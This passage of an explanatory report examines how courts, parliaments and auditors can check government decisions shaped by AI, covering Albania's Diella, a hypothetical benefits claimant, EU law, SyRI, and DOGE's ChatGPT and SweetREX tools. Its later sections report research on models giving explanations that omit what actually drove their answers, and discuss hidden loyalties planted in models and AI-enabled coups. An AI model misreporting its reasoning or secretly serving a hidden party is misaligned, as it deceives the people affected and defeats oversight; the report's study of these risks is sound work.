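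The president's legal adviser argued that the constitution provides no way to suspend a member of the cabinet, ACQJ reports, and parliament's lawyer argued that an indefinite suspension amounted to a dismissal, which is a matter for parliament. In December the Constitutional Court had temporarily let Balluku return to work. In February it left the suspension in force without ruling on the substance, according to Tirana Times' *Deputy Prime Minister Resuspended By Court Ruling* (2026), and attention turned to whether parliament would lift her immunity.

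The procedure was messy and the courts' authority was in dispute throughout, but a court kept a powerful minister out of her office because she was a person whom prosecutors could investigate. Nobody can do this to Diella, so if the system had favoured a bidder, prosecutors could only look for a person who had configured it, fed it bad data or signed the result. In the AKSHI case, they had people to investigate.

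### Does calling it a tool help?

The strongest argument for the ruling is that if Diella has no powers, no official can tell a losing bidder that the minister for AI made the decision. Rama is responsible for setting up and running the system, and whoever runs the tender is responsible for the award. An Albanian minister who blamed the system, as a minister in Westhaven might blame the list, would contradict the Constitutional Court.

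In practice, it could still be unclear whether the official or Rama should answer for a mistake. Suppose Diella wrongly ranks a road builder last because it misread the company's accounts. The official who signed the award could truthfully say that she doesn't control the system that produced the ranking, and Rama could truthfully say that he only runs the platform and that the award was her decision. Neither answer would explain the mistake. Calling Diella a "tool" settles who held the legal power, but a committee trying to find out what went wrong would have to question the official and Rama together, probably with an engineer from AKSHI.

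The ruling also leaves in force the decrees, signed by the president, that call Diella a "virtual minister". Even without legal effect, that title can give people the impression that Diella directs the government. The court considered the legal question of whether the decrees gave Diella power, but had no occasion to consider whether they misled anyone about who holds it.

Still, the opposition would have gained less from winning than it may seem, because striking out the AI's title would not have stopped officials from relying on the system. Annulment would have removed some words from two decrees. AKSHI could have continued to run the same software on the same tender data under the name "procurement assistant", since ministries routinely use software without asking a constitutional court.

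Suppose Westhaven's health minister named her closure system "Minister for Hospitals". Under the Albanian approach, opposition politicians couldn't challenge the name, but the town could challenge the closure in an ordinary court. That seems roughly right, since the closure is what hurts people. But the challenge comes late and covers one hospital at a time. Westhaven may have the money for a lawyer while the next four towns don't, and no judge would look at all forty closures together. The 39 members wanted early review of the whole arrangement, and the Albanian court found no basis for it in their case.

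Courts in other countries may find grounds to rule on an AI's place in a cabinet. The ruling here depends on the wording of Article 131. If the constitution had let a parliamentary minority challenge any act of the government, the judges would have had to decide whether the AI's title itself was lawful.

### What can still reach a court

If the cabinet issued a regulation requiring every contracting authority to accept Diella's ranking, a fifth of parliament could still challenge it immediately in Albania's Constitutional Court, because it would be a general rule. They could also challenge a law that gave Diella powers. A judge who doubted such a law while hearing an ordinary case could suspend the case and refer the question to the court. The government therefore exposes itself to these kinds of review only if it tries to make Diella's role binding and general.

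Politicians can also end the arrangement without a court. The decrees concern Rama as the appointed prime minister, so his successor probably wouldn't inherit the responsibility for Diella unless a new decree assigned it again.

A company that loses a tender has the most practical route to a legal challenge. It can complain to the contracting authority and the Public Procurement Commission, which reviews tenders, and then go to the administrative courts. Unlike the 39 members, it would have a direct interest and a decision that harmed it. It could argue that the authority had to judge the bids itself, without having to prove that Diella's title is unconstitutional. It could also quote the Constitutional Court's statement that a technological tool can't replace a public power.

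The authority would presumably respond by producing an official's signature. To pursue its case, the company would have to find out what Diella's output was, whether the official had read the bids, and whether that official had ever departed from the ranking. If the company won, the court could cancel the award and send the tender back. Diella would still be running and might process the data for the second tender.

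## How can a citizen challenge a decision that an AI shaped?

Most people who deal with a government's AI system are seeking something like a disability benefit rather than an Albanian road contract, and they can't afford a lawyer.

Joan Pell, an invented Westhaven resident, carried crates at the fish market until she hurt her back. The benefits office uses a language model that reads each claim and its medical records, recommends an outcome and drafts a letter, which an officer signs. Joan's letter explains that she doesn't qualify because she can walk 200 metres unaided. It leaves out that the model based its recommendation mostly on four missed hospital appointments, which it treated as a sign that her back wasn't troubling her much. She missed them because Westhaven's hospital had closed and the nearest one is two bus rides away.

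To get the refusal reversed, Joan has to learn that an AI system was involved, get reasons, see the file, ask the office to reconsider and, if that fails, go to court. Most of the rulings on these steps are about older scoring software, and only one discussed here, from New York, is about a chatbot.

### Finding out

Joan's letter carries an officer's name, so nothing in it would lead her to suspect that an AI was involved. If Westhaven were in the European Union, the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), would give her rights against decisions based "solely" on automated processing. But the office would argue that the decision wasn't solely automated because an officer signed the refusal.

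The EU Court of Justice made that answer harder to defend in its 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. SCHUFA had argued that it only calculated scores and that banks decided who got a loan. By the court's reasoning, Joan's rights would depend on how much the officer relied on the recommendation, whoever signed the letter. The comparison isn't exact, because SCHUFA and the banks were separate companies while Joan's office does both jobs. Governments may also pass laws that permit automated decisions with safeguards.

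The EU's AI Act avoids this argument about the word "solely". Article 26(11) requires organisations to tell people when a high-risk AI system makes or helps to make decisions about them (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, 2026). But this duty won't apply to benefit systems until December 2027.

Dutch officials had no such duty when they used SyRI, a government system that compared people's records to find possible benefit and tax fraud. The Hague District Court found in *ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2020:1878* (2020) that officials could keep a risk report on someone for two years without telling them. People could ask to see the register of reports, but few would think to ask if they didn't know a report about them existed.

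### Getting reasons

Joan already has a reason, the 200 metres, but EU law may entitle her to more. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes a case in which a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation clear enough for them to understand and challenge the decision. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the central requirement, that the explanation must cover the "procedure and principles actually applied". According to the court's full judgment, *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), a company can't satisfy this by handing over a complex formula, but it might by explaining how different personal data would have changed the result.

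Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation, which applies even when a person makes the final decision. It covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of most of the systems in Annex III, the act's list of high-risk uses. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken" (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). Other laws can make exceptions, and the article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

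Joan's claim should qualify, because Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. The closure of her hospital probably wouldn't, since it wasn't a decision about one person's eligibility.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it has no practical effect yet. In July 2026 the European Union adopted a regulation that postponed the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027. In slides about the draft regulation, included in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the European Commission said that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so nobody has to provide the explanation that Article 86 requires. The final regulation postponed the same rules as the draft.

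Joan might have to wait even longer, because systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If her office installed its system in 2026 and did not change its design, she might get no explanation under Article 86 until then. Enforcement is also behind schedule. In summer 2026, several member states still had no authority to supervise certain AI systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

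A language model also makes it easy to write reasons for a decision. An overworked officer might once have sent Joan two lines. A model can draft two pages that respond to everything she wrote. She is better off if those pages are accurate, but she has lost the short letter as a useful sign that nobody had thought about the claim.

### Whether the reasons are real

Experiments suggest that a model's account of its reasons can leave out what changed its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed language models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always "A". The models then tended to pick "A" on new questions even when it was wrong, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

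Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, but even these detailed explanations can be incomplete in ways a reader can't detect. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints into questions and examined the cases in which a model used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of those cases, and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek did so in 39%. Both models are now out of date, and a hint in a quiz is much simpler than a medical file, so these percentages don't measure how often a benefits letter would mislead.

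Another Anthropic team, led by Jack Lindsey, looked inside a model while it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school, which is a valid method but not the one the researchers had observed.

Human officials also give reasons that aren't their real ones. An officer who disliked Joan could have written the same sentence about 200 metres, and judges have always had to deal with that possibility. A lawyer can question an officer under oath, which is pointless with a model. But an expert can do something with a model that is impossible with an officer, which is to run it again with one fact changed, much as a newspaper could test Lee's question to Gemini.

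Suppose the model recommends refusing Joan in 90 runs out of 100, but in only 20 once the expert deletes the missed appointments from the file. The appointments clearly made a large difference, whatever reason the office gave in its letter. This comparison is close to the kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case. It is probably more useful to Joan than asking the model why it recommended refusal, but it works only if the office has kept a full record and can still run the same version of the model.

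### Seeing the file

Governments have resisted this kind of disclosure. In the SyRI case, the Dutch state told the court that its system was a simple decision tree that gave people points for each risk indicator and flagged those above a threshold. The state refused to disclose the indicators because people might change their behaviour to avoid them. The Hague District Court said this left it unable to check whether the state's description was correct. It accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify some action, but found the law too opaque to satisfy the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges also found it hard to see how anyone could defend themselves against a risk report.

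The state's concern was reasonable, since people who know exactly what triggers an investigation can avoid it. But secrecy also prevented the state from proving that its system was as harmless as it claimed. A court could have examined the indicators in private. Courts and regulators already do something similar with trade secrets under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) explains in its Mondaq briefing that a company must give the protected information to a court or regulator, which decides what the person may see.

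Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, asked for more openness in two 2019 cases about schoolteachers. In the first, teachers challenged an automated procedure that had allocated jobs across the country. According to Desantis's *L'algoritmo nelle procedure valutative della P.A* (2019), the court's ruling of 8 April treated the algorithm as an administrative act in digital form and required its rule to be knowable. This meant judges could review the rule like any other official act. The second case concerned teachers' transfers, which the education ministry had arranged with an algorithm that nobody had explained to them. In December the court ruled against the ministry and set out three principles, listed in AteneoWeb's *Algoritmi in ambito amministrativo*. People are entitled to know that an automated process exists and to receive meaningful information about its logic.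 A decision with significant effects must not rest on the algorithm alone. The algorithm's operators should use suitable methods to prevent discrimination.

These principles are harder to apply to a language model. The ministry could have published the rule that sorted the Italian teachers because somebody had written it, but Joan's office had no written rule about missed appointments. The model drew the connection from its training, and publishing its billions of numerical settings wouldn't help her. An Italian judge might decide that no language model can meet the first principle. A more lenient judge might accept the system prompt, the office's guidance and a set of test results in place of a rule. The 2019 rulings support either approach.

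### Asking the office to look again

Joan will probably have to ask the office to reconsider before she can go elsewhere. A second officer then opens her file, and if the model's recommendation is at the top, it may influence him as it did the first officer. He may also run the claim through the same model again, but he learns very little from a second refusal based on the same records. The office could easily improve the review by hiding the recommendation until he has reached his own view.

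A chatbot can also help Joan at this stage by turning her complaint about the buses into a clear appeal in a few minutes, although the appeal may cite an invented legal precedent if she doesn't check it. If thousands of people do the same, the queue will grow and the office will be tempted to use its own model to answer the appeals.

A dispute in Houston, Texas, shows that an appeal can be worthless even when the office admits that mistakes happen. The city's school district used software from the company SAS to estimate how much each teacher improved pupils' test results, and relied on the scores when deciding whom to dismiss. SAS kept the method secret, so teachers couldn't check their scores. The district also wouldn't promptly correct a wrong score, because that meant rerunning the whole analysis, which could change other teachers' scores.

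In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers take their claim of unfair procedure to trial, finding that they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were right. He reasoned that a public body should give up a secret method if it can't treat people fairly while using it, and he didn't order SAS to reveal its secrets. But he rejected the teachers' argument that the scoring was irrational, because American constitutional law lets governments use quite crude tools. The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify. The case therefore ended without a final judgment, and other courts don't have to follow the ruling.

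### Going to court

In many countries Joan could first go to a tribunal that decides benefit claims afresh. That is often her best chance, because the tribunal can listen to her describe her back and the buses, and ignore the model. In judicial review, the judge asks only whether the refusal was lawful. The grounds for review vary between countries, but these five are common.

| Ground | What the judge asks | Can a well-written letter satisfy the judge? |
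|---|---|---|
| No legal power | Did the law allow this body to make the decision, and did that body really make it? | No. A letter can carry the right signature but can't create a power. |
| No adequate reasons | Can Joan tell why she lost? | Usually. Language models are good at writing explanations. |
| Irrelevant factors | Did the office count something it should have ignored, or ignore something it should have counted? | Yes, if the letter leaves out the missed appointments. |
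| Unfair procedure | Did Joan have a proper chance to answer the case against her? | Partly. A letter can state that an officer considered her evidence, even if he didn't. |
| Irrationality | Was the refusal so unreasonable that no sensible office could have made it? | Nearly always, because a model can find some argument for most refusals. |

Joan's best arguments are that the office counted an irrelevant factor and that it never let her explain the appointments. Both depend on evidence that isn't in the letter. A judge who sees only the sentence about 200 metres will probably think the refusal was lawful. Courts should therefore be suspicious when an office can't produce the model's recommendation and the documents behind it. Otherwise, offices could win cases by keeping no records and would have little reason to keep them.

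A judge in New York had much better evidence. In April 2025 the US National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) cancelled more than 1,400 grants to scholars and institutions, according to *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026) by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the organisations that sued. The grants were worth over $100 million. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* reports that staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body then associated with Elon Musk, admitted under questioning that they had used ChatGPT in their search for projects connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). One of the projects they labelled as DEI was an anthology of short fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union.

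On 7 May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal power to make them. The government had argued that if anyone had sorted grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* reports that McMahon rejected this, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". She also looked past the formal chain of command and found that DOGE had ended the grants, not the NEH's chairperson or anyone else at the agency, in a passage quoted in Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*.

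The ruling gives Joan a useful argument, because her office can't avoid responsibility for an unlawful factor by blaming the model. But the plaintiffs had an unusually easy task because DOGE had used ChatGPT to write what the SDNY Blog calls "DEI rationales", so the criterion that made the cancellations unlawful appeared in the AI-written reasons. More careful officials could have asked for reasons about scholarly quality and probably got them just as quickly. The plaintiffs would then have needed the prompts to show what the officials were really looking for.

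### What winning gets her

If Joan wins a judicial review, the judge will usually send her claim back to the office, as an Albanian court could send back a tender. The office could then use the same model to draft a second refusal that avoids the mistake the judge identified. A better order would require an officer to decide without seeing the model's output, or at least to remove the missed appointments from the file first.

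The humanities organisations' victory was also incomplete. McMahon permanently blocked the government from enforcing the cancellations and ordered it to withdraw its letters, but Reader Supported News reports that her order did not require it to pay the grants immediately. A scholar who had already abandoned a project, or an archive that had dismissed its staff, would not get back the lost year. Joan has the same problem on a smaller scale, because she has to pay rent while the court considers her case.

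Her victory also doesn't help other people who missed appointments after the hospital closed. The office may have refused hundreds of them for the same reason, and most won't appeal. Australia's government had claimed unlawful debts from hundreds of thousands of people under its Robodebt scheme before it conceded a test case. A court that finds a mistake in a shared model should therefore ask how many other decisions the mistake influenced, although judges often can't reopen decisions that nobody has challenged.

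### Single decisions and whole policies

Courts work best with a case like Joan's, which has a claimant whom the decision harmed, a date and a law to compare the decision with. Suppose instead that the health ministry asks a model how to save money, and the model suggests spending less on disability benefits and more on roads. The minister includes the idea in a budget, and parliament approves it. The advice may affect Joan more than the missed appointments did, but it has no legal effect of its own that a judge could cancel. Judges are also reluctant to choose between benefits and roads, with good reason, since voters can't remove them if they choose badly. Even a more visible arrangement can escape review, as Albania's opposition found when it challenged Diella's title.

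Two of the cases above show that this limit has exceptions. In the Netherlands, civil society groups, a trade union federation and two individuals challenged the whole SyRI law without waiting for someone to lose a benefit. They won, and The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* declares that the law has no binding effect. In New York, organisations challenged more than 1,400 cancellations together. The American Historical Association's *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs learned of the role of DOGE's staff from sworn interviews and internal records obtained through the court. A scholar with a single cancellation letter might not have been able to afford that work or see the pattern.

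Group cases could help Joan in the same way. If a claimants' organisation collected 300 refusals from towns that had lost a hospital and 300 from similar towns that hadn't, it could check whether missed appointments counted against people in both. A court could then examine the office's practice as a whole. Article 110 of the AI Act makes collective actions by consumer organisations possible, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But the EU law behind those actions covers businesses that harm consumers, so it would apply more easily to a bank than to a benefits office. The claimants' organisation would probably have to rely on national rules like those that let the Dutch groups sue.

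Records and group cases help most when a policy produces many similar decisions, because each refusal letter is evidence and its recipient is a possible claimant. They help much less when a ministry decides not to build a clinic because a model advised against it. Nobody receives a letter about that decision, and even a complete record of the model's advice would be more useful to a parliamentary committee than to a judge.

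## What can parliaments, auditors and civil servants still stop?

Suppose the health ministry drops a plan for a new clinic in Westhaven on the advice of its AI system. A court would probably have nothing to review, but Westhaven's member of parliament can still ask the minister why.

### Questions need a witness

The minister can answer that all the evidence was weighed. A committee can learn more by calling the officials who prepared the decision and pressing them for reasons. If the ministry only consulted the system, one of them may explain that the clinic was dropped because too few doctors had applied to work in the town. If the ministry has routinely adopted the system's recommendations for three years, an official answering truthfully may be able to say only that the system recommended dropping the clinic and nobody looked into it, which doesn't explain the decision.

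*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people can question an official about a decision, but that an AI system's decisions may become too complex for anyone to review. For a decision about a clinic, though, the committee can learn a lot from ordinary facts about how the ministry used the system. Governing for Impact, an American policy group, asked for such facts when a federal agency proposed a new rule. Its questions, listed in Ascher's *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, included what prompts staff entered, what the AI produced and how staff checked it. Ascher isn't sure that US law requires full disclosure, but thinks the agency probably owes a reasoned reply.

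Westhaven's committee would need records of the prompts to get reliable answers. It would also help if the ministry had to name an official for each system who could defend its recommendations. Even then, the governing party often has a majority on the committee and can refuse to call that official. In Albania, a quarter of the members of parliament can force an inquiry, which at least gets the opposition a hearing, though inquiries can take years.

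### Auditors need access

An auditor doesn't need a witness if she has the system's logs and permission to test it. She could check which patient numbers the system used for Westhaven, and whether its forecasts for other towns came true. But first she has to know that the system exists. The US government's inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI on 13 April 2026, of which 1,818 were in operation or on trial, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. Agencies report these uses themselves, so an auditor can't tell from the inventory alone whether an unlisted tool is unused or unreported.

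The auditor may also need rights that the ministry's contract with the AI supplier doesn't include. US agencies usually buy AI through a procedure for commercial products, on much the same terms as any other customer. Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA*, by James Goodwin and Arvind Salem, explains that this makes it hard to compel a supplier to hand over training data or audit logs. Goodwin and Salem want agencies that use AI to make rules to negotiate individual contracts, which would take longer.

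Goodwin and Salem want information about training partly so that courts can judge whether a model learned from racist or sexist material. That information would probably not help an auditor much, because almost every large model has learned from such material, and the data wouldn't show whether it affected the clinic. She would learn more from the logs and from testing the exact version the ministry used. The ministry should ask for these rights before it signs the contract, while the supplier still wants the sale.

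Auditors also need technical skill. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) ask whether America's existing watchdogs are equipped to oversee government AI. These include the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, and the inspectors general, who work inside the agencies they examine. Rozenshtein, a law professor, had earlier suggested a new inspector general for AI, with technical experts and clearance to see secret systems. But he also warned, in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), that agencies can capture their inspectors.

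### Money and majorities

An auditor can't make the minister build the clinic. Parliament can refuse to fund the AI system, and in a parliamentary democracy it can remove the government with a vote of no confidence. Both need a majority, which the governing party usually controls, and its members would risk their own seats. They might take that risk over a large scandal but probably not over one clinic. Cutting the system's budget can also leave the work undone if the ministry has already dismissed the analysts who used to do it.

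Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, wants the US president to need approval from Congress before using AI in a few areas where abuse would be especially dangerous, such as criminal investigations and domestic intelligence. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe 2026) proposes that Congress ban AI in these areas by default. To use a system there, the president would have to send Congress a description of it, with test results and planned safeguards, and Congress could then pass a law permitting that system. Testing and some narrow tools would be exempt. O'Keefe compares this to the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. He reasons that if one system can do the work of a whole department, its design matters at least as much as the choice of the department's head.

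At present, the executive carries on when Congress can't agree, but under the plan's default ban the system would stay switched off. O'Keefe accepts that this could also block useful systems. He proposes a new congressional office with separate experts for the majority and the minority, so that each party has technical advice it trusts.

The ban would be hard to pass, because the president could veto it and Rozenshtein finds a veto-proof majority very hard to imagine. In countries where parliament chooses the government, the ban might pass easily, but the same majority would then approve whatever system its ministers proposed, unless approval also needed some opposition votes. O'Keefe's list would also leave out most everyday government, probably including Westhaven's clinic.

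### Officials who refuse

Officials can act sooner than parliament, because they see an order before it takes effect. Suppose the minister tells her staff to move the clinic's money to a marginal constituency, which the law forbids. According to O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, American officials might refuse an unlawful order because the law protects them from dismissal for refusing, a later administration might prosecute them for obeying, and they have their own moral and political views. They can also tell Congress or the press, as officials did with the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

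An official's refusal works as a check only if she recognises that the order is unlawful and is willing to risk her career, and if the minister cannot find someone else to carry it out.

Officials who can check a government can also use their independence to delay lawful policies that voters chose. Rozenshtein, who once worked at the US Justice Department, calls the federal bureaucracy "very hard to govern". He recalls President Harry Truman's prediction that his successor, the former general Dwight Eisenhower, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and "nothing will happen". A government elected to build clinics might reasonably want less of this resistance.

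### An AI tool for cutting regulations

In 2025 American officials had to review an AI system's recommendations under political pressure to accept them. DOGE, the cost-cutting body that used ChatGPT when cancelling humanities grants, had built a tool to find federal rules to abolish. Public Citizen's *WaPo* quotes a Washington Post report that the tool was meant to analyse about 200,000 rules and that DOGE aimed to eliminate half of them by January 2026.

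The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) was the first to try SweetREX, a tool named after the student who created it and run mainly on Google's Gemini. It examined each section of a regulation, assessed whether a statute required that section, and recommended keeping it, deleting it or deleting part of it. Staff entered their responses in a spreadsheet, and the software used them to draft the legal documents.

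DOGE's guide for reviewers, *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), told staff that they were "in full control" but made elimination "the default case". An official had to write three or four sentences to save a section that the tool had marked for deletion, but only about one to delete a section that it would have kept. The tool's prompt was more than 8,000 words long, and its criteria included whether a rule impeded innovation or cost private parties more than it benefited the public. Because these are political judgments, much of what looked like AI direction came from the people who wrote the prompt.

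At least one reviewer caught mistakes by the AI tool. According to Lambert's *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations*, a HUD employee told the Post that the tool had wrongly judged language in "a couple places" to be outside the statute. We don't know how many mistakes other reviewers missed.

It isn't clear what the tool achieved. Goodwin and Salem write that DOGE used it to review more than a thousand sections of HUD's rules, and reportedly to write all the deregulations at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. But FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* reported in May 2026 that the documents don't show whether HUD abolished or wrote any rules based on the tool's output. HUD's public list of AI uses doesn't include the tool, and its press office didn't answer FedScoop's questions.

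The government as a whole fell far short of DOGE's target of 100,000 rules. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026) finds that only 218 of the 646 deregulatory actions the administration reported for its first eight months changed the federal code of regulations. Most of those 218 removed rules for programmes that were already obsolete, including tobacco schemes that Congress had ended more than 20 years earlier. One action can remove several rules, so these figures aren't directly comparable with DOGE's target. Revell's *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations in push to save* (2026) reports that the administration published a new plan in July 2026 aimed at 702 rules.

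Nobody has shown that officials' objections decided the outcome. Before repealing a rule, agencies usually have to invite public comments and give reasons that can withstand a court challenge. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports growing concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. Repeal is also politically difficult. The GW centre points out that established companies sometimes want to keep a costly rule because it deters new competitors.

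The case gives better evidence about how the public finds out about such tools. The Post relied on leaked documents and four officials. The legal group Democracy Forward obtained the reviewers' guide through freedom of information requests. Its *Administration is Violating Public’s Right to Know How AI is Being Used* describes how the group had to sue HUD and the State Department over other requests that went unanswered. HUD's list of AI uses did not include the tool, so an auditor who relied on that list would have missed it.

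Other departments may soon have fewer people who could notice a mistake or report one. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) notes that the Department of Transportation has reportedly been planning to have Gemini write proposed rules. Staff there feared being left only "to proofread this machine product", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*. PYMNTS reports that the department employed about 57,000 people when Trump returned to office and has since lost almost 4,000, including more than 100 lawyers.

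### What if nobody is left to refuse?

Anyone who wants to seize power illegally, or to stay in office after losing an election, has always needed help from soldiers, police and officials, and the attempt fails if enough of them refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check. It could do much of the work of soldiers, police and officials, and its makers could build it to obey one leader. The danger is greater if a small group has much more capable AI than everyone else, because nobody else could resist that group effectively.

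In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson estimates the risk of an AI-enabled coup at about 10% over the next 30 years. This is a personal judgment, since there are no past cases to count.

The argument depends on how many people AI has to replace. A system that drafts regulations can't guard a building or arrest a judge, so a leader would still need soldiers or capable military machines. Human refusal is also less reliable than the argument may suggest, because officials and soldiers have often carried out unlawful orders. A leader would only have to replace enough people that the remaining refusals didn't matter. Parliament might not notice when a government reached that point, because each replacement could look like an ordinary efficiency saving.

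Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also worry about hidden loyalties. An AI system could appear to serve the ministry while secretly favouring whoever had tampered with it, perhaps someone at the supplier rather than in government. The loyalty could also spread if the supplier used the system to help build its next model. No such loyalty is known to exist in a government's system. Whoever planted one would have to get it past colleagues and testers, and it would have to survive later training. But an ordinary audit might miss it, because a system that gave sound advice about hospitals for years would pass every test that used hospital cases. Finding it would require deeper access to the model than most ministries have, and testers who don't depend on the supplier.

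Rozenshtein describes how a leader could gain more control without a coup. A president can form a view on perhaps 20 or 30 major issues and has to leave the others to officials. A model trained on the president's speeches, orders and posts could predict his views on those other issues, including wetlands permits and organic food labels, and agencies could check every memo against the predictions. Rozenshtein says existing technology could do this. As an early example of the monitoring involved, he cites DOGE's use of Meta's Llama 2 model to classify federal workers' replies to a mass email about their jobs.

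Rozenshtein acknowledges that this could look like democracy working as intended, since the Supreme Court has stressed that only the president and vice president are elected by the whole country. But he thinks the idea that every official decision should reflect the president's wishes takes the Court's reasoning to an absurd conclusion. The arrangement also might not give the president much control. The president has no view on most wetlands permits, so the model would have to invent one, and the aides who maintained the model could influence thousands of decisions the president never saw. Rozenshtein suggests that the president could check a sample, but checking a few dozen decisions would miss most errors.

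Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments could become less responsive to people even without an ambitious leader. In their account, governments respond to people partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, and that need weakens as AI takes over more of this work. They compare this to states that live on oil revenue and can therefore be less attentive to their citizens. Automated police and surveillance could also make protest less effective, and machines would not refuse to fire on a crowd, as soldiers might if their relatives were in it.

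Oil money doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Politicians also court pensioners, who do little paid work but vote in large numbers. A government may therefore stay responsive as long as it can still lose an election, although Kulveit and colleagues could reply that elections depend on officials and soldiers who would uphold the result. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises their scenario for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. The technology has kept improving, but governments adopt software slowly, which gives parliaments some time to decide which jobs should stay with people.

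### Software that refuses

Developers could try to build refusal to break the law into the software. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose designing AI agents to obey human laws. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, add that before giving agents any power, governments should verify that they obey the law even when instructed to break it. An agent designed this way would refuse an order to move the clinic's money unlawfully. It might refuse more reliably than a person, because it has no income or career to protect.

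The proposal gives AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) finds a precedent in Spanish law, which recognises certain entities without legal personality. The people who deployed an agent would still have to answer for its failures.

Someone also has to decide what the law means. If the agent treats the government's lawyers as the authority, a biased legal opinion could lead it to obey an order that a court would later find unlawful. Human officials face the same pressure, but they may disagree, while thousands of copies of one model would probably make the same mistake. A government that controls the model could also retrain it to be less strict, so outside auditors would have to keep testing the version in use.

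O'Keefe himself accepts that the law will always have gaps and that clever AI systems will be good at finding them. Law-following AI would also do little to limit the control Rozenshtein describes, because he thinks current constitutional law allows most of it. For example, an agent that obeyed every statute could still apply the president's supposed opinion to every permit.

### Parliaments and auditors with AI of their own

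AI could also strengthen the bodies that check a government. Westhaven's member of parliament might have two assistants, who would need weeks to read the files on all forty hospital closures. A language model could summarise the files in an afternoon and flag six towns where the ministry appeared to have used old population figures, and the assistants could then check those figures. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask whether the executive's own systems could send updates to congressional committees, or comply automatically with subpoenas (legal demands for evidence). They also suggest that one AI system might audit another without revealing the secrets it had access to.

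They nevertheless expect AI to help presidents more than legislatures unless the law intervenes. A president can order every agency to adopt a system, while members of Congress belong to rival parties and have to agree first. The opposition may not benefit either, as in Albania, where the prime minister promised assistants only to his own party's members. Faster reading also doesn't help if the ministry withholds the files. Parliament should also be careful about where it buys its AI. If the ministry's model underestimates the dangers of Westhaven's coast road, a committee that uses the same model may not notice the error.

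## Which checks worked when governments followed faulty automated systems?

Australia and the Netherlands both ran faulty automated systems for years while lawyers, ombudsmen, journalists and members of parliament objected. The Australian system claimed debts from people on benefits, and the Dutch one helped officials choose which parents to check for fraud. Neither used a language model, but inquiries later questioned ministers and officials at length, so the evidence about how checks performed is better for these systems than for any newer AI system.

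### Robodebt: dividing by 26

Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and those earnings affect their payment. In 2015 the Department of Human Services began using annual totals from the tax office's records to find people who had under-reported, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the system divided a person's annual earnings by 26, the number of fortnights in a year, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.

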